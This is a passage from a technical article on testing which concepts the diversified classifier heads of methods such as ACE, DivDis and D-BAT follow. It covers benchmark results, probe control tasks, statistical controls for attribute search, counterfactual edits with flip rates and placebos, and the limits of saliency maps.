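| CIFAR-MNIST | Car or truck | Digit 0 or 1 |
| Waterbirds-CC | Bird | Background |
| CelebA-CC | Hair colour | Gender |
| Multi-NLI-CC-Binary | Whether two sentences contradict | Presence of a negation word |

They set the mix rate of the target data to 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 and trained two heads with each method, using three random seeds per configuration. They then used the test labels, which a real user would not have, to decide which head to score on which concept. But choosing the better pairing adds little to the scores, because there are only two possible pairings and the test set is large.

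The main measure was the gain in accuracy over ordinary training, averaged over both concepts. The possible gain depends on the mix rate $r$. Two identical heads that are right on every aligned input have an average accuracy of $1 - r/2$, however they label the conflicting inputs. This average is 50% at a mix rate of 1 and 95% at a mix rate of 0.1. With only 5 points left to gain at 0.1, a small gain there may be close to a perfect result.

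ACE with a lower bound of 0.1 on disagreement (ACE 0.1) beat all the other methods at a mix rate of 0.1, but its accuracy fell as the mix rate rose. ACE 0.5 did best at mix rates of 0.5 and above. DivDis did best at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, as Benoit and colleagues had found on images that joined a digit to a car or truck. In that earlier work, the best head's accuracy on the intended label fell by up to 30 points at other mix rates. In the tests by Daniels and colleagues, D-BAT's median accuracy was low at every mix rate. They attribute this to datasets where neither concept is much simpler than the other, so the first classifier may not settle on one of them.

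They also tested the methods on ordinary Waterbirds, where the source data include 240 images with mismatched backgrounds. In one version, both heads learned only the bird labels. In the other, the second head learned background labels instead. The last column of the table comes from this second version:

| Method | Bird | Background | Bird, worst group | Background, with background labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
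| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% | – |
| ACE 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% | 89.7% |
| ACE 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% | 94.8% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% | 92.4% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% | 91.8% |

D-BAT's bird accuracy is lower than the 78% that always answering "landbird" would give, and its standard deviation is 19.4 points. These results probably reflect the settings more than the method. Daniels and colleagues list a penalty weight of 0.15 for D-BAT on Waterbirds-CC and reused their earlier settings here. Pagliardini and colleagues got their best Waterbirds results with a weight 1,500 times smaller, and D-BAT improved on ordinary training in their own runs.

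### What a head at 73% is following

The formulas above suggest that DivDis's background accuracy of 72.9% comes from a head that uses both bird and background, rather than from a weak background head. The Waterbirds test set has a mix rate of 0.5, so $a + b = 2 \times 0.729 = 1.458$. If the head is right on every aligned image, it agrees with the background on only 46% of the conflicting images and with the bird on the other 54%.

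Ordinary training gives a more realistic value for $a$. Two heads trained without a penalty should behave almost identically, so the 84.7% and 63.1% can be treated as scores for one function. Solving the two equations gives 97.8% accuracy on aligned images and agreement with the background on 28% of conflicting images. If the diverse heads are equally accurate on aligned images, the DivDis head agrees with the background on 48% of conflicting images and the ACE 0.5 head on 84%. The DivDis head would then score about 75% on the bird, slightly more than on the background it was matched with.

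The network could have learned the background better than this, since DivDis reached 92.4% with background labels. But with bird labels only, a head that predicted the background perfectly would get the 240 mismatched source images wrong. Training therefore pushes the head back towards the bird on the images that distinguish bird from background.

Knowing the share of "waterbird" answers would narrow the possibilities further. If a head gives this answer for 23% of images, the same share as in the source labels, and half the images show water, it can match the background at most 73% of the time, because at least 27% of all images will show water but be called "landbird". DivDis has an optional term that pushes heads toward the source share. If it was active in these runs, it could account for the average score, although it did not stop the head with background labels from doing much better.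 The average alone is not enough to tell this explanation apart from a blend or from random answers on conflicting images.

Daniels and colleagues conclude from the complete-correlation benchmarks that ACE's heads correspond to "semantically meaningful human concepts". The claim is reasonable for ACE when its lower bound suits the target data. The two attributes were fixed in advance, so nobody searched for attributes that happened to match the heads, and on ordinary Waterbirds ACE 0.5 came within about 4 points of a head trained on background labels. The claim is less convincing for DivDis's second head.

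Even with 90.7% accuracy, the background head may not follow the background alone. Waterbirds on land make up only 11% of the images, so a head could label 84% of them by the bird, follow the background everywhere else, and still reach 90.7%. Such a head would be close to the "either" rule. The bird head's worst-group accuracy of 70.9% rules out the "both" rule for that head, and a worst-group accuracy for the background head would show whether it is close to "either". The loss alone does not rule out a bird head paired with an "either" head, since the version of ACE used for Waterbirds accepts disagreements that all go in one direction.

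The benchmarks also favour a positive result, because each was built around two clear concepts, with target data arranged so that the concepts conflict. A high score shows that a method can separate the concepts under those conditions, but not how often heads would match a human concept in data that was not built this way.

### Probing the shared body

Researchers can also use annotations to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts an attribute from the list of numbers the shared body produces for each image. If the probe predicts the background accurately on new images, the body represents the background, but the heads may not use it. Both heads receive the same numbers, so the probe's accuracy can't distinguish between them. With a body pretrained on ImageNet, probes might accurately predict background, brightness and many other attributes before anyone has trained a diverse head.

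A flexible probe can also learn the attribute largely by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, examined this problem in ELMo, an early language model. Their probes predicted the part of speech of each word in a sentence from ELMo's representation of it. For comparison, they created a control task by giving every distinct word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by memorizing the random tag for each word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

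| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe is no better than the linear one at the real task, but it can memorize almost any set of labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer made the probe more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, a common way to restrain a network by randomly switching off units in training, did not reliably help. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make the word easier to identify.

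Control tasks need some adaptation for images, because photographs don't recur as words do. In Waterbirds, a user could give each bird species a random label and test the probe on new photographs of the same species. If the probe does well, it could also have learned "waterbird" by memorizing which species are waterbirds. This hardly works for backgrounds, because there are only four types. There are six ways to give two of them one label and two the other, and two of those six are the real land–water division and its reverse.

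The method remains in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, presents it as a baseline for probes, but there are good objections to it. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, whereas a control task gives it one tag everywhere, so the control may be unnaturally easy for a memorizer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity gave the wrong ranking. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task, which would have made it the least selective of the probes compared, but other evidence in the paper contradicted that ranking. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot contain information about random labels, because a representation that identifies each word makes those labels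 easier to learn, whatever the capacity of the probe.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be encoded using the representation, which avoids tuning the probe for selectivity. None of these refinements shows which information a head uses. To find that out, the user has to score the head's own answers and then, ideally, edit the attribute and see whether the answers change.

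### Searching many attributes

The comparisons so far use attributes chosen beforehand. If a user searches many annotations for the one that fits best, some will fit well by chance. CelebA, for example, has 40 annotated attributes, including smiling, wavy hair and lipstick.

Suppose 40 attributes are independent of one another and each is present in half of 200 images. A head that answers at random matches any one attribute on 50% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{200}$, or 3.5 points. A user who allows reversed labels counts a 40% match as 60%. Across the 40 attributes, the largest deviation from 50% in either direction averages about 2.4 standard deviations, so the best match averages about 59%. For one random head in twenty, the best match is about 61% or higher.

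The best match averages 53% with 2,000 images but about 76% with 20. A user who looks for an attribute to explain 20 disagreements will therefore usually find one that seems to work.

One remedy is to find the best-matching attribute on half of the images and test only that attribute on the other half. If the head is random, the attribute's expected match on the second half is 50%. Testing on fewer images makes the estimate less precise, with a standard deviation of 5 points for 100 images.

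A permutation test uses all the images. The user shuffles the head's predictions among the images, records the score of the best match among all 40 attributes, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If the best match for the unshuffled predictions scores higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. Each image keeps its full set of annotations, so the test also works when attributes are correlated or some are more common than others.

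A head can beat chance even when the user has picked the wrong attribute, because that attribute may coincide with the one the head follows. If the annotations for lipstick and heavy makeup agree on 90% of faces (an invented figure), a head that follows lipstick perfectly will match makeup on 90%. To test makeup separately, the user can shuffle the head's answers only among faces with the same lipstick annotation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for probes of language models. The success rate it studies depends on a state's position in the chain of reasoning, so it shuffles labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes still did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so position alone could not explain their results.

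Regression can handle several correlated attributes at once. The user predicts the head's answer from all of them, and each coefficient estimates the effect of one attribute with the others held fixed. It is important to include products of attributes as well. With bird, background and answer coded as 0 or 1, the rules in the Waterbirds table give these coefficients in a linear regression:

| Rule | Bird | Background | Bird × background |
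|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Background | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Either | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Coin toss when they conflict | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The calculation needs images from all four cells, so it is impossible on the Waterbirds-CC source data. (Logistic regression, the usual choice for yes-or-no answers, also breaks down when an attribute predicts the head perfectly, because the best coefficient is infinite. A penalty on large coefficients prevents this.)

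Both the relative and absolute strengths of the coefficients are worth reporting. In a toy problem with three input features, Lee and colleagues correlated each head's predictions with each feature and rescaled the three values to sum to one. DivDis heads came much closer to relying on a single feature than independently trained networks did. But after rescaling, a head with correlations of 0.2, 0 and 0 looks the same as one with 1, 0 and 0, even though the first head's predictions are mostly noise.

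Regression also becomes less reliable as the list of attributes grows. *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty Aware* (2023) tested methods that explain a classifier by scoring a list of candidate concepts. Twelve concepts were relevant, and they related to cars, planes and tags added to the pictures. As the researchers added irrelevant animal concepts, two existing methods gave steadily worse explanations. Their own method, which accounts for uncertainty in the estimates, still ranked the relevant concepts highly when the list included 50 irrelevant ones.

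### When no attribute matches

A head that matches every attribute poorly may be noisy, blend several concepts, or follow a concept nobody annotated. Annotation errors also lower the score. If 5% of the background labels are wrong, a perfect background head will score 95%.

Agreement between training runs helps to separate these cases. Suppose matched heads from two runs agree on 95% of held-out target images, but the best regression predicts only 73% of their answers (these figures are also invented). Random noise would differ between the runs, so it cannot explain the gap. The heads probably follow a stable pattern that the attributes do not capture. If the two runs agree on only 74%, there may be little left to explain.

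A missing attribute can be hard to find even after someone thinks of it. In the earlier example of 1,000 target images, one head classifies images by bird but reverses its prediction whenever the image is bright. It predicts "waterbird" for half of the images in every combination of bird and background, so random predictions would produce the same table. Annotating brightness does not help by itself, because the head's predictions match brightness on 50% of images too. The pattern appears only when the user cross-tabulates bird and brightness, which shows that the head predicts "waterbird" for either 0% or 100% of the images in each cell.

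## Editing one attribute at a time

Annotations can show that a head's answers correlate with an attribute, but not that the head uses it. If every target image with water is also bluer than every image without, annotations cannot be used to distinguish a head that responds to blue from one that recognizes water. Editing an image can separate the two. For example, a researcher can replace the forest behind a landbird with a grey lake, leave the bird untouched, and run both versions through the network. If a head's answer changes, something in the edit caused it.

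The basic measurement is the flip rate. For a head $h$ and an edit $e$ made to $n$ images, it is the share of images on which the head's label changes:

$$F_e(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[h(e(x_i)) \neq h(x_i)\big]$$

The calculation doesn't require correct labels, but it misses smaller changes, such as a drop in probability from 0.95 to 0.55. *Causal Effect Regularization* (2023) uses a graded alternative, ΔProb, to measure how much a text classifier's probabilities depend on a spurious attribute such as race or gender.

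Editing also creates conflicting images, which are scarce at a low mix rate. Swapping the backgrounds of 100 aligned images produces 100 conflicting ones.

### Images made of separable parts

The swap is exact when the image was assembled from separate parts. In the MNIST-CIFAR data that Lee and colleagues used, each input is a handwritten digit joined to a small photograph of a vehicle. The source data pair every zero with a car and every one with a truck, while the target data contain all four combinations. To test a head, a program replaces the zero with a one and keeps every pixel of the vehicle. In a separate edit, it keeps the digit and replaces the car with a truck.

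Each swap needs a placebo edit, which carries out the same operation without changing the attribute, such as replacing a zero with a different zero or a car with a different car. The placebo shows how often a head changes its answer because of handwriting, paint colour or instability.

Waterbirds allows nearly the same thing, because its images are cut-out birds pasted onto separate scenes. Anyone with the cut-outs can put the same bird on several backgrounds. Replacing a lake with an ocean, or a broadleaf forest with a bamboo one, makes a good placebo. Swapping birds is less clean, because birds differ in size. A pelican covers more of the scene than a wren does, so swapping them also changes how much background is visible. Matching the birds by size reduces the problem.

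Aligned AI, the company where two of the ACE paper's authors work, built the HappyFaces benchmark around the same ambiguity as Armstrong's example of smiles and written words. Every image shows a smiling or unsmiling face with "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on it. In the labelled set, the word always matches the expression. The unlabelled set contains all four combinations, and the validation set has equal numbers of each. A user who has the face without any writing can change the word and nothing else. Aligned AI does not say in its announcement whether any face appears with both words, so making new pairs is safer than looking for existing ones in the released images. The expression is harder to edit because a smile also changes the cheeks and eyes.

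Aligned AI warns that an algorithm can label 75% of the HappyFaces images correctly while behaving mostly at random, as the coin-toss rule does on Waterbirds. Flip rates reveal such a head because it changes its answer about half the time, whichever attribute the user edits. This happens because each swap turns an aligned image into a conflicting one or the reverse. The same check would be useful on MNIST-CIFAR, where Lee and colleagues report a target accuracy of over 75% for DivDis.

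A program can also add an attribute to photographs and control it completely. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) adds a watermark to the lower right corner of CelebA faces, with smiling as the label. The spurious attribute is the watermark's opacity, which runs from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid), and 0.5 divides transparent from opaque. A user could raise the opacity in small steps and record where each head's prediction changes. The prediction should change somewhere in the middle of the range if the head learned the watermark, but stay the same if it learned smiles. Raising the opacity from 0.7 to 0.9 would be a placebo, since both values count as opaque.

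### Which of several cues a network follows

With more than two candidate attributes, the test needs more combinations. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) describes a set-up for this, named after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which measures how flexibly people can change the rule they use to sort cards. The set-up uses $K$ cues, such as colour, shape and size, each with $L$ possible values. In every training image, the cues and the label all have the same number, so colour 1 always appears with shape 1, size 1 and label 1. A classifier can therefore get every training label right by using any one of the cues.

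At test time the cues vary freely. In one of their examples, the test image is a small blue triangle, where the size has number 1, the shape number 2 and the colour number 3. The network's answer therefore reveals which cue it used on that image. For each cue $k$, Scimeca and colleagues calculate an accuracy over all combinations,

$$\mathrm{acc}_k(f) = \frac{1}{L^K}\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_K} P\big[f(X_{i_1,\dots,i_K}) = i_k\big],$$

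where $X_{i_1,\dots,i_K}$ is an image with those cue values. A network that scores 100% on one cue must score exactly $1/L$ on each of the others.

Scimeca and colleagues trained three kinds of network, ten times each, on two datasets. The first was DSprites, a set of simple shapes on a black background, to which they added four colours. Colour was clearly the dominant cue. Accuracy for it was near 100% with every design, and two of the three designs scored the expected 33.3% on the other cues. The second was UTKFace, a collection of face photographs annotated with age, gender and ethnicity. The networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but none of the three dominated. When the leading cue was left out, the networks relied most on size in DSprites and on gender in UTKFace.

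None of the three UTKFace cues could by itself explain the networks' perfect accuracy on images like those in training. Scimeca and colleagues take this as a sign of a further, unlabelled cue. They may be right, but a network that combined the three cues could give similar results. For example, a majority vote among ethnicity, gender and age also gets every training image right, and with two values per cue it scores 75% on each of them. Editing one cue at a time would distinguish these cases, because each edit would flip the majority vote half of the time but would not change the predictions of a network that follows some fourth cue.

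Such edits are easy in DSprites, because it contains every combination of its factors. For any image, a program can look up another that differs only in shape or only in colour. UTKFace has no photograph of the same person with a different ethnicity, so comparisons of accuracy use photographs of different people, which may also differ in lighting, pose and picture quality.

Scimeca and colleagues also needed networks that followed the less popular cues, so they trained on all combinations of cues, with the chosen cue as the label. The same method gives a positive control for edits. A classifier trained on mixed images labeled by background should change its prediction on nearly every background swap, and if it doesn't, the edits are at fault.

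### Counting flips on 200 images

In an invented example, a user edits 200 target images from a bird-and-background dataset in four ways. Head A is supposed to follow the bird and head B the background. Head C is the novelty head from the earlier example, which follows the bird but reverses its answer on bright images. The table gives the number of images on which each head changes its answer:

| Edit | Head A | Head B | Head C |
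|---|---|---|---|
| Bird swap | 164 | 14 | 165 |
| Background swap | 8 | 170 | 12 |
| Brightness change | 7 | 9 | 150 |
| Placebo | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Heads A and B pass if the bird swap flips head A often and head B no more than the placebo does, and the background swap flips head B often and head A no more than the placebo does. Both heads pass. The background swap flips head A 8 times, close to its 6 flips under the placebo. The bird swap flips head B 14 times, twice its placebo count, but the gap is only about one and a half standard errors, so more images would be needed to tell whether the bird has a small effect on head B.

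The test needs both bird swaps and background swaps. With only bird swaps, a head that flips on every edit would look like a bird head, and with only background swaps, head A would be hard to distinguish from a head that gives every image the same label.

Heads A and C fail as a pair because they respond to the bird and the background in almost the same way. Heads B and C are more worrying because they pass the criterion for bird and background, and only the brightness edit shows that head C responds to brightness. A user who didn't think to edit brightness would miss this.

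Recording the direction of each flip can help reveal that a head depends on a hidden condition. When the user replaces a landbird with a waterbird, a bird head should go from "landbird" to "waterbird". Head C does this on dark images and the opposite on bright ones. If half of the images are bright, about half of its 165 flips go the wrong way, which is a clear sign of a hidden condition even if nobody knows that the condition is brightness.

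Flip rates also identify the blends that average accuracy can hide. With perfect edits to the 1,199 Waterbirds validation images, the five rules discussed earlier would give these rates:

| Rule | Bird swap | Background swap |
|---|---|---|
| Bird | 100% | 0% |
| Background | 0% | 100% |
| Both (waterbird and water) | 50% | 22% |
| Either (waterbird or water) | 50% | 78% |
| Coin toss when they conflict | 50% | 50% |

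The background head that Daniels and colleagues trained with ACE 0.5 on ordinary Waterbirds was 90.7% accurate. It could reach that accuracy while labeling 84% of the waterbirds on land by the bird, or its errors could be random. Swapping the bird would distinguish these cases because it creates many more waterbirds on land. In the first case, the swap would change the head's prediction on about 42% of the images, because half of them have a land background and the swap there either creates or removes a waterbird on land. If the errors were random, the swap would change the prediction on about 17%.

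### Natural photographs and text

Most photographs cannot be separated into a bird and a background, so a generative model has to redraw the picture to edit it, and it may change more than the user asked for. One way to avoid this is to generate the original too. *Facing Asymmetry* (2024) tests how classifiers of facial expressions respond to facial symmetry, using 200 artificial people whose heads come from FLAME, a model of facial geometry, and whose skin comes from the Basel Face Model. Such software can render the same person twice with only one setting changed, so the user doesn't have to check whether the edit also changed the person's age or hair. But rendered faces may differ too much from the photographs a classifier learned from, so it is worth checking that the classifier labels the unedited renderings sensibly before counting flips.

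Text is easier to control, because a person can read every word that changed. CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews that Abraham and colleagues released in 2022, includes versions that people rewrote to change one aspect, such as the food or the ambiance. Several annotators then rated each version overall and on each aspect. Their ratings show whether a rewrite meant to change the food also changed what readers understood about the service.

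*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) builds a complete spurious correlation from CEBaB by keeping only positive reviews that mention ambiance and negative reviews that don't. This gives 4,038 training examples and leaves 4,279 counterexamples for testing. A model trained on the filtered reviews learns to predict positive sentiment when a review mentions ambiance. If two diverse heads were trained on these data, one might track sentiment and the other ambiance. To test the ambiance head, a user could add "I have no opinion on the ambiance" to a negative review, with "I have no opinion on the parking" as the placebo. Praise for the ambiance would be a poor edit because it also makes the review more positive.

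Some pairs of attributes need more careful wording. In the Multi-NLI benchmark, simply adding "not" to one sentence usually changes the label as well as the spurious attribute. But contradiction and negation can vary separately. If the first sentence is "A man is asleep on a train", there are four possible second sentences:

| | No negation word | Negation word |
|---|---|---|
| No contradiction | A man is asleep | A man is asleep, not awake |
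| Contradiction | A man is awake | A man is awake, not asleep |

Moving along a row tests the response to negation, and moving down a column tests the response to contradiction. "A man is asleep, or sleeping" is a suitable control for the negation test because it adds two words without adding a negation. Writing hundreds of such sets takes time, but a language model could draft them for people to check.

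Existing datasets sometimes contain suitable pairs. *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* (2020) identifies pairs of minimally different examples with different labels in data for sentiment analysis, sentence comparison and questions about images. The label changes in every pair, so these pairs only test the intended concept, and testing the spurious attribute still requires separate edits.

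### When the edit itself causes the flip

An edit can change attributes it was supposed to leave alone. Suppose a generative model changes the background in 90% of images, but in 4% it also turns a waterbird into a landbird or the reverse. A perfect background head would then flip on 180 of 200 images and a perfect bird head on 8. These are close to the counts for heads B and A in the example above, so the editor could account for most of the apparent imperfection in those heads. To estimate the two rates, the user can ask annotators to label a sample of the edited images without seeing the originals. A separate classifier can label a larger sample, provided it doesn't share the body of the network being tested. If the bird's outline is known, pasting the original bird back over the edited picture removes most of the unintended changes to the bird.

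Heads can also react to traces that the editing software leaves, such as a smooth texture or a faint seam, even when people can't see them. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) discusses "unlearnable examples", training images with noise crafted to be so easy to learn that a network trained on them generalizes very poorly to ordinary images. These traces aren't designed to have this effect, but they could if the target data that the heads train on includes edited images. The placebo should therefore be made with the same software. Asking the generative model to replace a forest with another forest leaves the same kind of trace as replacing it with a lake, whereas adding random noise or changing the contrast would not.

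A single placebo rate for all images may still be misleading. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) applied one fixed perturbation to all the training images of a fully trained network. The network's predictions flipped far more often on images that went against the spurious correlation than on those that fitted it. Kumar attributes this to the network using one shared rule for the images that fit the correlation and memorizing the others individually, which makes its predictions on them fragile. The effect was strong enough to identify the exceptions without background annotations. Using them to rebalance the training data raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using true group labels.

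Kumar's result is for labelled training images, so it may not hold to the same degree for unlabelled target images. But it is a good reason to calculate placebo rates separately for aligned and conflicting images. If a placebo flips 2 of 100 aligned images and 12 of 100 conflicting ones (invented figures), the average of 7% is wrong for both groups. A background swap that flips 10 of the 100 aligned images would then look close to the average, even though it flips five times as many of them as the placebo does.

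Editing can also produce unrealistic combinations of attributes. In CelebA-CC, the source data contain only blond women and dark-haired men. In the target data at a mix rate of 0.5, one of the two conflicting groups makes up 49% of the images and the other, evidently blond men, makes up 1%. Recolouring men's hair blond therefore produces pictures of a kind that is rare in the heads' training data. If a gender head flips on them, it may be responding to an unfamiliar kind of face rather than to hair colour. The best control is to compare the edited pictures with real pictures of blond men. If the head labels the real ones correctly but not the edited ones, the editing is causing the errors. However, a sample of 1,000 target images contains only about ten blond men, so the user may have to find more elsewhere.

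Better editing cannot fully isolate gender, because there is no single correct version of a face with only the gender changed. Turning a man's face into a woman's can involve changes to the jaw, eyebrows, beard, make-up and hair length, so a flip shows only that the head responds to at least one of these changes. Separate edits can narrow it down. A head that flips when the model adds lipstick to a man's face, but not when it changes the jaw, is probably following make-up. The hair-colour head may also flip under a gender edit, because generative models may lighten the hair when they make a face more feminine. Editing hair colour is more informative here than editing gender, because the edit is well defined and a head that truly follows gender should not respond to it.

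Race is at least as difficult. *Causal Effect Regularization* measures ΔProb for race in tweets and in online comments, where the true effect of race is unknown, so a low ΔProb could mean either that the classifier ignores race or that the edits failed to change what the classifier responds to.

### Searching for an edit that flips a head

All the edits so far start with a named attribute. A search instead starts with a real image and a chosen head, and looks for a small change that makes the head switch its answer. People then work out what changed. For head C, a successful search would often brighten or darken the image, and a person comparing the two versions could identify brightness even if it wasn't on any list of attributes to test.

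When an edit is found by searching until the head flips, the flip rate is not evidence that the head tracks a concept. It is also difficult to find an edit that a person can interpret, because neural networks can switch their answers after changes too small for a person to see, called adversarial perturbations. An unrestricted search will usually find one of these first, and it won't show which concept, if any, the head uses.

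One remedy is to require that the edited image remain plausible. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) examines what such edits contain by training new classifiers on the edited images. Each image is labeled with the class the edit was meant to produce, which is wrong for the original image. The new classifiers were still accurate on unedited images, so the edits must have added features that predict the class. This is a useful check on edit quality, but it doesn't show that a person could see the difference, because classifiers trained on imperceptible adversarial changes did about as well.

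On Waterbirds, however, classifiers trained on plausible edits depended much less on the spurious correlation than those trained on adversarial ones, and their worst-group accuracy was 12% better than with ordinary training. This is good for training but may be a drawback for explaining a head, because it suggests that the search tended to change the bird even when the original classifier relied heavily on the background. If so, a person who looked only at the edited pictures would underestimate how much the background mattered.

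Another remedy is to search among settings that already have a meaning. *Facing Asymmetry* uses a generative network to find facial expressions that strongly activate a classifier's output for an emotion, then averages them over its 200 artificial people. The results are easy to interpret. For "happy", the classifiers differed in how wide the grin was and how open the eyes were. For "sad", they differed in the strength of the frown, but the muscle that draws the eyebrows together played no part. However, the search can only find what the settings describe. If a classifier learned to associate glasses with sadness, a search over facial expressions would not reveal it.

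An attribute suggested by a searched edit needs the same test as any other named attribute. If the edits for head C mostly change brightness, the user changes the brightness of 200 new images, adds a placebo and counts the flips for every head. The search can run on each head separately, and recording how the other heads respond helps to interpret the edit. An edit that flips head C but not head A points to something on which the two differ, whereas an edit that flips both has probably changed the bird itself.

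## Visualizing what each head responds to

Editing works best when the user already has an attribute in mind. A user who doesn't can visualize what the head responds to, either by marking the parts of a real image that raise its score or by generating an image that maximizes the score. Both are good ways to get ideas about an unknown concept, but a picture that looks meaningful is weaker evidence than it seems.

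### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that contribute most to a classifier's score. A user can draw a map for each of two heads to find out whether they use different parts of the same image.

Grad-CAM, a common way to draw such maps, works with the feature maps in the last convolutional layer of the shared body. Each feature map is a small grid of numbers, where a high number means that the network has detected some pattern at that position. Many image networks average each feature map over all positions and pass the averages to the heads. If head A is linear and gives weight $w_{A,k}$ to the average of feature map $F^k$, its Grad-CAM map at position $(i,j)$ is proportional to

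$$M_A(i,j) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_{A,k}\,F^k_{ij}\Big).$$

Both heads use the same feature maps, so their saliency maps differ only because their weights differ.

Lee and colleagues drew Grad-CAM maps for two DivDis heads on the digit-and-vehicle images of MNIST-CIFAR. On one randomly chosen source image, both heads predicted the same label, but one map covered the digit and the other covered the vehicle. Six more source images in the appendix were just as informative. They argue that a person who knows the label is about vehicles could choose the right head from the first image alone. Unlike comparing the heads' answers, comparing their maps requires no target labels or conflicting images. Lee and colleagues also suggest automating the comparison with existing object outlines. In Waterbirds, for example, a program could measure how much of each map falls inside the bird's outline. If the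 bird covers 20% of the image, an evenly spread map would have 20% of its total there.

Seven images are very little evidence. If they all come from one trained network, they are close to a single observation, because a head that focuses on the vehicle in one image will probably do the same in the next. Two heads with random weights would also produce different maps, and if each favoured one half of the image at random, their choices would differ half the time. Lee and colleagues do not describe a comparison with random or retrained heads.

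Maps help most when the concepts occupy different regions. Two of the CelebA tasks that Lee and colleagues constructed use concepts that overlap, pairing a slightly open mouth with lipstick in one and heavy make-up with big lips in the other. A map centred on the mouth fits an open-mouth head and a lipstick head equally well. Hair colour and gender also overlap, because a head that follows gender may rely on hair length. Brightness affects the whole image, so the map of a head that follows it may have no clear focus. Even for birds and backgrounds, each position in a late layer depends on a large area of the original image, so a highlighted area on the bird could partly reflect the water around it.

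### Whether maps reveal an unknown cue

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested saliency maps on networks whose spurious cues they had chosen. They added a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. To check that a network had learned the cue, they added it to images that the network had placed in other classes and measured how often the prediction switched to the cue's class, a flip rate like those for edited birds and backgrounds. They called a network spurious if the rate was above 85% and normal if it was below 10% for every cue and class.

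They then compared the maps for tagged images with an ideal map that marks only the tag. Their similarity measure is 1 for identical pictures, and they treat 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high:

| Method | Hand X-rays, spurious network | Hand X-rays, normal network | Dogs, spurious network | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
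| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag whether or not the network used it. On dogs, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better for normal networks than for networks that relied on the tag. A map that highlights an object is therefore poor evidence that a head uses the object, unless the map looks different for a head known not to use it. All four methods also performed poorly on the blurred background, even though the researchers knew what to look for. Grad-CAM was not one of the four, so its error rates could be different.

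A user who doesn't know the cue may have only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from spurious and normal networks on such images and concluded that the maps would not help a user detect the tag, but their numbers are less clear. On hand X-rays, the similarity between the two networks' maps was 0.75 for Guided Backprop but only 0.35 to 0.39 for the other methods, which is weak by their own standard. Those maps did differ, but showing whether the tag was the reason would require comparing two normal networks trained with different seeds. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations from spurious and non-spurious networks, and it argues that some types of explanation may reveal unknown cues. Someone with two diverse heads can compare their maps too, but has no head that definitely ignores the spurious attribute, so a difference between the maps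 shows only that the heads work differently, which the user probably knew already.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For spurious networks, those who saw only the predictions gave a median rating of 4. Those who also saw SmoothGrad maps gave a median of 3, whether or not the researchers had told them about possible spurious cues. They gave normal networks a 4, so the maps helped a little, but they still didn't clearly reject the spurious networks. The only median below 3 was a 2, given to spurious networks by participants who knew about the possible cues and saw scores from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a prediction depends on concepts the user has named.

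Some newer studies ask people a different question. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students with computer vision experience to rate maps from three versions of a network on whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. High ratings would not show that the students could detect a wrong cue, because a sharp map of the wrong object can look sufficient.

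### Generating an image for the difference between two heads

Feature visualization generates an image instead of marking an existing one. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) describes the basic procedure. A program starts with an image $x$, often random noise, and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises a score $s$:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial s(x)}{\partial x},$$

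where $\eta$ sets the size of each step. The program usually finds only a local maximum, so it is best to repeat the procedure from several starting images.

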